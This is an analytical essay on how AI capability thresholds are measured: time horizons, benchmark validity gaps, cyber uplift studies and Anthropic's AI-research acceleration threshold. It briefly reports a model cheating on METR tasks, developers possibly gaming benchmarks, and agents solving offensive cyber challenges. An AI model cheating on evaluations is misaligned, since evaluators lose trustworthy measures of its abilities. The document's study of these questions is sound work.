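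The bias could also go the other way if researchers who come to trust their agents give them harder and vaguer tasks, because the success rate would then rise more slowly than the agents' ability. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the improvement.

In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, because a system can complete some long tasks and still fail most shorter ones.

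### Naam's comparison

We can use METR's formula to convert OpenAI's success rates into rough time horizons if we treat every task in a band as having the band's middle length (2.8 or 5.7 hours). The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours 15 minutes in October, doubling roughly every five months, a pace similar to that in many tests. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are fragile because they extrapolate the curve far below two hours, but they help explain why people can disagree about the pace of progress from the same data.

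In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares horizons from real work inside OpenAI and Google with horizons derived from benchmarks, focusing on the 80% horizon. He calculated the benchmark horizons by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR's measure. For the same models, the benchmark-derived 80% horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

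Naam also estimated that the best models available on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart or the AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid AI progress, would predict.

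One of the three objections Naam lists to this comparison is that the index may not be the right measure. This objection weakens the larger ratios. With a curve as steep as GPT-5's, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of about 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks, but in METR's own November tests the best models reached only about one working week. The objection affects the smaller ratios less. If one working week is the 50% horizon, the same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 7 hours, which is 35 times OpenAI's 12 minutes and doesn't depend on the index.

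Even a large lead by Anthropic over the other companies couldn't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because they compare OpenAI's and Google's models with work inside those same companies. The ratios don't establish whether Anthropic has a similar gap. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. The 26% is a share of the work rather than a success rate, so nobody can convert it into a horizon. Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing data as detailed as OpenAI's.

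The objection about impossible tasks undermines the ratios most. Some requests can't succeed however able the agent is, such as those that depend on a file that no longer exists. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. With a curve like GPT-5's, that shrinks its 80% horizon by a factor of 5.7. If 19% are impossible, the horizon shrinks by a factor of about 42, more than either of Naam's ratios for matched models. At 20%, the agent can have an 80% horizon only if it never fails a possible task. A 50% horizon is much less sensitive, and would fall by a little under half if 19% of tasks were impossible.

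The number of impossible requests can't be determined from OpenAI's figures, but 19% is plausible for everyday requests that nobody has checked. Even so, impossible tasks probably don't explain the whole gap. A model with a 50% horizon of one working week and a curve like GPT-5's should succeed on about 89% of tasks of two to four hours. If 19% of the tasks were impossible, that would fall to about 72%, still far above the 46% that OpenAI observed. Naam's ratios are therefore a poor measure of the validity gap, but the gap looks real. At least for tasks of this length, it is better described as success at about half the rate that tests predict than as a horizon 33 times shorter. Some of the remaining difference may come from OpenAI's researchers using weaker models for some tasks.

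### Why tests can make models look too capable

Test tasks usually come with clear instructions and everything needed to complete them, whereas real work often begins with finding out what someone wants and where the relevant information is. *APEX-Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark that tries to recreate some of these conditions. Professionals spent 5 to 10 days building each simulated workplace, with files and software, and then wrote tasks that use them. The benchmark has 480 tasks in 33 workplaces, and experienced professionals estimated that the tasks take one to two hours on average. The best of eight models in January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded on 24% at the first attempt. At the time, METR estimated that the best model could complete half of software tasks that take a person about five hours. The more realistic conditions may be one reason for the difference, but the benchmark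 also covers a different kind of work.

Automatic scoring is another source of overstatement. In its *Research Update* (August 2025), METR scored agents on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects, both by running tests that the projects' maintainers wrote (algorithmic scoring) and by judging whether the maintainers could accept the work as it stood (holistic scoring). Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points), but when METR reviewed some of its work by hand, none was acceptable as it stood. The code often worked, but it had too few tests of its own, broke formatting rules or was of poor quality.

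In METR's larger follow-up study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written contributions to three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. A summary on daily.dev reports that the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the automatic score. Because maintainers don't always agree about what code is good, METR also had them judge contributions written by people, as a baseline. After adjusting for that baseline, the agents did about half as well as the benchmark indicated. LeadDev's *AI generated code passes far more automated tests than human* reports that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds of passing contributions, depending on the model.

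A factor of two is close to the shortfall in OpenAI's data, though the two studies measure different things and the match may be a coincidence. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting contributions included poor style, damage to other parts of the program and failure to do the main job. How much each reason matters depends on the threshold. A company that wants agents to replace its engineers needs code that others can maintain, but untidy code would be no obstacle to an attacker, whose program only has to work once. So halving a model's score on a cyber test because maintainers reject half of its code would be a mistake.

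Cyber tests can also overstate what a model could do in a real attack, because most of their targets have no active defenders. A defender who notices an intrusion can cut off access partway through. Success on an undefended simulated network shows that a model can find and follow a route into the system, but not that it could do so unnoticed.

Training can also widen the gap between test results and real work. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that only 14 tasks in METR's original suite took people between one and four hours, the range that the best models' horizons passed through that year. METR had published the topics of the tasks, and many were security contests or machine-learning exercises. A developer that trained on similar exercises could inflate its model's horizon, perhaps without meaning to, since developers already want their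 models to be good at security and machine learning.

The essay also argued that METR's exponential trend followed almost automatically from its choice of curve. A METR employee, replying in a personal capacity, fitted a quite different curve and still found an exponential trend. The employee attributed the trend to the tasks, whose lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and to models' raw scores, which rise at a fairly steady rate. Another reader removed METR's shortest tasks and found almost the same relationship between task length and success, though with more scatter. The statistical criticism therefore looks weak, but the criticism of the tasks is sound. A co-author of the original paper agreed that the limited number and range of tasks were among the main reasons people misread the chart. METR has since enlarged its suite twice, so a handful of tasks now affects the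 results less, but developers can still train for the same kind of work.

Some evidence suggests that progress is fastest in the areas developers train for. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have explicitly aimed to improve models in these areas, which suit training by trial and error because a program can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check. That would fit METR's finding that models still do poorly on tasks that require judgement.

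### Why tests can make models look too weak

Underestimating a model matters more to a safety team than overestimating it, because it can hide that the model has crossed a capability threshold. The best-measured cause of underestimation is a tight token cap. In cybersecurity, larger token budgets lengthened horizons three- to sevenfold. Real users may spend far more than evaluators do. EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and that researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000.

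Evaluators also often use simple tools. In METR's 2025 comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran in a basic general-purpose scaffold, and one built for programming might have produced more acceptable work. On SWE-bench Verified, a better scaffold raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by more than 24 points, which is the gap between automatic scores and maintainers' decisions.

Tests of agents working alone also don't measure what agents can do with human help. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The unaided success rate matters if a company wants to replace its researchers. For Anthropic's other condition, a doubling of the rate of AI progress, the success rate with help is more informative, because people who steer agents well could speed up research long before they become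 unnecessary.

Broken tasks lower scores in a less visible way. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular programming benchmark, were broken. If no correct solution could pass any of them, a perfect model would score only 70%, and a model that scored 56% would have solved 80% of the sound tasks. Some faults have the opposite effect and let wrong answers pass, so evaluators can't correct a score by dividing it by 0.7. In a graded test, broken tasks are a particular problem at the hardest levels, where evaluators can easily mistake them for very difficult ones.

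Broken test tasks and impossible requests at work both lower the 80% horizon, because they cause failures unrelated to task length and a model can fail only one time in five at that threshold. Differences between 80% horizons therefore depend partly on how carefully someone has removed bad tasks. METR checks its suite and repairs or drops faulty tasks, but nobody does that for a researcher's daily requests.

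The way evaluators score cheating can make a result too high or too low. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. The higher figure is beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure, and it includes credit for work the model didn't do. But the lower figure may be too low, since the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if no shortcut had been available. Rerunning the tests without the shortcuts would be more informative than either scoring rule.

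For AI research, the evidence from OpenAI suggests that tests overstate ability on balance. Assuming the same for cyberattacks would be risky, because there seem to be no comparable published success rates for attacks on real, defended systems, and larger budgets have a very large effect there.

### What a novice can do and what a model can do alone

Some capability thresholds concern how much a model helps people, and others concern what it can do on its own. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity includes making human attackers more effective, while its Critical threshold concerns a model that needs little human direction. RAND, a research institute, tested both abilities on the same challenges in two studies, and the results were very different.

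The first was a randomised trial commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave 157 people security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The challenges included three complete attack chains, in which a participant had to get through every stage of an attack on a test system. The uplift, or difference that access to AI made, in completing a whole chain was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

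On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. The 18-point gain is suggestive but far from certain, because the margin of error could have been as much as 16 points even if all 157 participants had been novices, and the actual groups were smaller. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues think the AI gave them basic skills or the motivation to keep going, rather than helping equally at every stage.

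The AI also refused to answer at least once for half of the people who had access to it, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the models with their safeguards on. That is appropriate for estimating the risk from a product as sold, but it may underestimate what a novice could do with a model with its safeguards removed.

RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agents were the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models running in Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands on a computer. They solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, while the people in the trial had been given eight hours. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only to deal with stalled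 processes.

The trial alone suggested that AI gave novices little help with a complete attack. A few months later, a novice who could install Claude Code could have completed the same challenges. The two studies don't show how much of the change came from newer models and how much from letting the model act rather than only give advice, but both probably mattered. In the trial, a person had to understand each suggestion, carry it out and notice when it had gone wrong, and failing at any of those steps could keep a capable model from helping.

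A difficulty-ordered test of a model working alone can't directly measure what novices can do with chatbots, and a human trial can't measure what agents can do alone. These abilities become more similar as agents become easier to use. If a novice only has to state a goal, they can do roughly what the agent can do alone, plus whatever they add by choosing targets and starting again after failures. Experts may still do better than novices on tasks that are too hard for the agent, because they can help it when it gets stuck.

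A human trial does have a control group, which a test of agents lacks. Google's threshold counts only the harm that AI adds, and measuring that directly requires seeing what people achieve without AI. But human trials are slow. RAND published its results in late May 2026, about nine months after the newest models in the trial were at the frontier. At the doubling time of 4.7 months that AISI estimated in February, cyber horizons would have grown almost fourfold in that time.

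Neither study included defenders. Sperisen and colleagues think that challenges with passive targets may soon be so easy that they no longer distinguish between models, and recommend tests in which people try to detect and resist the attack. Such tests cost more, and their difficulty would depend on the defenders' skill, which is hard to keep constant between tests. AI may also be making defenders more effective, so a test that gives AI only to the attacker could overstate the danger even if its targets were realistic.

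## How have developers and evaluators judged that a threshold was reached?

The best-documented case is Anthropic's threshold for AI research. Single-task tests stopped being informative, so the company and an outside evaluator turned to the slope of a capability index, staff interviews and confidential records. The result was so close to the threshold that informed readers disagreed about whether Anthropic had already crossed it. In cybersecurity, OpenAI restricted a model on preliminary evidence alone.

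### How a slope became evidence

In 2025 Anthropic split its AI research threshold into two levels. A model reached the first if it could fully automate entry-level research, and the second if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective computing power. Under that year's policy, Anthropic could release a model with its existing safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The company therefore had to show that the model lacked a dangerous ability.

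The acceleration condition in the July 2026 policy requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained earlier rate, with automated research as a plausible and substantial cause. Anthropic distinguishes that cause from more staff, more computing power or general productivity. The trend should also look likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

Tests of single tasks do not measure a rate of progress, but they can help rule out a doubling, because models that fail at ordinary research tasks are unlikely to double anyone's speed. Anthropic made a similar argument in February 2026, when it judged the risk of a catastrophe from automated research to be very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the evidence as internal test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of staff.

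METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion in May but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate it fully. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

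Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The company had become less confident of this because by August its most concrete tests, the task tests, had begun to "saturate", or reach their ceiling.

A capability index suits a threshold about speed of progress better, because evaluators can add harder benchmarks as models approach the maximum score on the old ones. The index's zero and unit are arbitrary, but adding 100 to every score or doubling every score wouldn't change the ratio of this year's rise to last year's. The ratio would be distorted, however, if a point represented more progress in some parts of the scale than in others.

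### What METR found

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. It had scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

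Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. That range is a judgement based on all the evidence, including non-public evidence.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fit the data about equally well. The assumption of equal steps therefore matters more here than measurement error.

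METR also got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. The index may have rated Anthropic's earlier models too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the first explanation is right, some of the apparent acceleration did not happen.

There is less evidence about what caused the acceleration. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (roughly 2^0.8). Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day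 or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors speed up. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In one interview excerpt, a researcher's favoured explanation appears only as a redacted "non-AI factor". Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

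The redactions weaken the published case that AI was the cause more than the case that the rate doubled, because METR could publish the index results. But the policy requires only that AI be a plausible and substantial cause, a much lower standard than proof. The first requirement, a doubled rate, is harder to meet.

### Had Anthropic already crossed the threshold?

Anthropic stated in the filing for its share offering in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) quotes the filing and concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

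METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, covers the models Anthropic had at an earlier date, 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold".

Brinsa describes how Anthropic's public and private statements differed. The public version of the August report said that progress had "not yet" sped up by a factor of 2. In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less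 than two". That seems right, because the gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either figure.

The policy's exact wording gives some reason to doubt Cotra's reading. The central index estimate is 1.9, not 2. The policy also compares the current rate with the fastest sustained earlier rate, while METR compares it with the rate over the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If part of that period was unusually slow for Anthropic, as METR thinks possible, the increase over the company's best earlier pace would be smaller than 1.9.

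However, the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. A company that measures 1.9, sees the figure rising and knows how its unreleased models perform could hardly claim to expect less than 2. Anthropic seems to have ended up in a similar position. According to Zinner, it determined in November that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models.

### Faster researchers and faster progress

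Part of the confusion over this threshold comes from mixing up how much faster staff work with how much faster models improve. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence (staff voted with emoji), and it doesn't mean that the company's models were improving 12 times faster.

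AI capabilities improve through more training compute and better algorithms. In Anthropic's example, progress at double speed produces an 81-fold gain in a year. If compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which normally takes three years. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of progress would require algorithms to improve roughly two to three times as fast as normal, a range that allows for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

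Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally and computing power keeps growing as before, the work has to speed up by the square of the target speedup, or about four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that researchers would now have to work about ten times faster to keep overall progress at double speed.

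The match with the staff's answer of 12 is only weak confirmation, because the polls were very informal and different assumptions would give a quite different requirement. The calculation is more useful as a warning against treating smaller figures as evidence that the threshold was reached. Kwa (2026) estimated in July that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, based on their merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's conclusion. Even if it was correct, a doubling of output would be far too little to meet the threshold on Cotra's assumptions.

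### Other lines through the same points

METR's figure of 1.9 comes from fitting two straight lines that meet in October 2025. Other shapes are possible, and they lead to different forecasts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's index used to rise 15 points a year and then rose 29 points in the latest year. The company may have settled into a new pace of 29 points a year. Or a single unusually large model may have added 14 points while the normal pace stayed at 15. Or the large model may have added 5 points while the normal pace rose to 24, which is 1.6 times the old pace. All three explanations fit the latest year's gain, but they predict gains of 29, 15 and 24 points for the next year.

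The obvious candidate for a jump is Mythos, a family of Anthropic models above the older Opus family. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Anthropic's own estimates had also risen over the autumn, from at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model.

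Even if a jump alone is ruled out, there could still have been a jump combined with a smaller change of pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that this combination matched the points quite well.

| How the line is drawn | Recent pace compared with earlier pace |
| --- | --- |
| METR, main analysis | 1.9 |
| METR, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
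| METR, with other developers' models | 1.4 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos and a steeper slope from then on | 1.63 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos and a steeper slope ten weeks later | 1.69 |

The last two rows use the pace before Mythos as their baseline. That baseline probably includes some months after October 2025, when METR thinks progress had already sped up, which may be partly why the ratios are low. dprkay also doesn't treat the ratios as a refutation, and suspects that the pace was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026 and only recently reached about double. On that view, METR is right about October, but a forecaster who assumed a full year at double speed would put the start of the acceleration too early.

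The slope also depends on which models are included. The Opus models alone rise by 34.8 points a year, and the Mythos models by 27 to 29. These slopes can't both last, since Opus would soon overtake Mythos, the larger family. The Opus models may be catching up by learning from Mythos, which would make the Opus slope a poor predictor of future gains.

Another objection is that AI-assisted research may not be the cause of Anthropic's faster progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models without such reasoning. In a comment in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, written after METR's assessment, nostalgebraist points out that this speed-up came from OpenAI's models and that Anthropic's showed none at the time. Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly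 doubled a year later. Anthropic may therefore have got the same benefit from large-scale training in reasoning, only later.

This explanation is simple and doesn't rely on confidential evidence. METR partly agrees with it, but thinks other factors also mattered a great deal in late 2025. The explanation fits a single bend better than a continuing acceleration. Anthropic's index should now rise along a straight line if reasoning training is the whole cause, and keep getting steeper if AI assistance is compounding. Results from a few more models could help decide between the two, although the error bars are wide.

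In an earlier study of several capability measures, Epoch AI fitted a range of curves to past data and compared how well each predicted results not used in the fitting. This is a more disciplined way to choose between trend lines than judging them by eye. Such a test would have little data to use here, because only one year of one company's models comes after the bend.

### Can the companies' indexes be compared?

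Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google DeepMind attributed an above-trend score for Gemini 4 Argon to more computing power and organisational investment. OpenAI's November report on research acceleration included an "OpenAI ECI" as a measure of output, alongside lines of code changed and research experiments.

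The three indexes don't establish that AI is speeding up research at one company but not at another. Their points can't be compared unless someone fits all the models together on the same benchmarks. Ratios of slopes avoid the problem of different units, but they depend on the baseline. On the public index, a company whose models followed the best scores would show more than a doubling of pace if its baseline ended before September 2024, and no acceleration if its baseline began after that date. OpenAI had its bend in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025, so a baseline running from March 2024 to October 2025 affects the two companies' ratios very differently.

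The companies would also have to treat unreleased models the same way, since METR's result depended partly on them. And a ratio of two rates doesn't measure how high the rates are. A company that goes from 10 points a year to 20 has doubled its pace, while one that holds steady at 25 has not accelerated but is still improving faster. A threshold defined by acceleration would flag only the first company, even if the second had the more dangerous models.

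Comparing the indexes could still be useful. If AI assistance is the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, slopes should also steepen at other companies whose researchers rely heavily on similar agents, perhaps after a delay. Google DeepMind's steady line is some evidence against a general effect, though its researchers may use AI differently or face other bottlenecks.

### A cyber decision on preliminary evidence

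On 7 August 2026, OpenAI confined its model Astra to higher-security research environments because of preliminary evidence that the model might have Critical cyber capabilities. It later announced that Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI's September account does not describe the preliminary evidence, so readers can't tell from the account how much graded tests contributed.

Published tests of GPT-6 Astra show what graded results can contribute to deciding whether a threshold was reached. Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges use real products without planted flaws, so they come fairly close to testing one part of OpenAI's Critical definition, the ability to find unknown flaws. The 86 challenges that the model solved are direct evidence of that ability. Its position on Irregular's difficulty scale adds much less, partly because the levels were not in a reliable order. Its failures in the hardest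 group are weak evidence that it falls short of Critical, since OpenAI's definition doesn't require a model to solve challenges of that difficulty.

### Ruling out a capability and showing that it is present

A few convincing successes can show that a model has a capability. Ruling the capability out is harder, because the developer has to show that the model would still fail with better tools, more tokens and more attempts. If a model fails all ten independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, since a model with that rate would fail all ten about one time in twenty.

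Once a model reaches a test's ceiling, the test can't rule out greater capability. A critic quoted by wunan on LessWrong made this complaint about an earlier system card, in which all the AI research tests were close to saturation and heavy users reported a median twofold speed-up. The critic saw very little evidence against an imminent acceleration. Someone in the same discussion objected that people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. Both points can be right, because self-reports are poor evidence of a speed-up, and a developer with nothing better can't rule one out.

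The acceleration threshold is even harder to judge, because no single success can show that a rate has doubled. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values above and below 2, so it neither establishes a doubling nor rules one out. A rule requiring Anthropic to act unless it could rule out a doubling would have required action in August, when the company's private estimate was just below 2, while a rule requiring proof of a doubling might still not require it. The policy leaves the choice between these standards to Anthropic, since the threshold is met when the company determines that it is.

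The two possible errors also affect different people. A developer that declares a threshold too early mostly harms itself. OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of how much. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by a further 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of what was freed. The figures don't include the value of the Astra research that OpenAI postponed. Anthropic could lose more, because it has promised to delay development if it has such a model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, and can't make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.

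If a developer declares a threshold too late, much of the harm falls on people outside the company. For thresholds on AI research, the harm from a delay also grows as the research speeds up, because a model can help to build its successor for months before outsiders learn how capable it is. METR's view that the models of 15 July might already have crossed the threshold became public on 5 November, almost four months later. If research were moving twice as fast, that delay would cover more than seven months of progress at the old rate.
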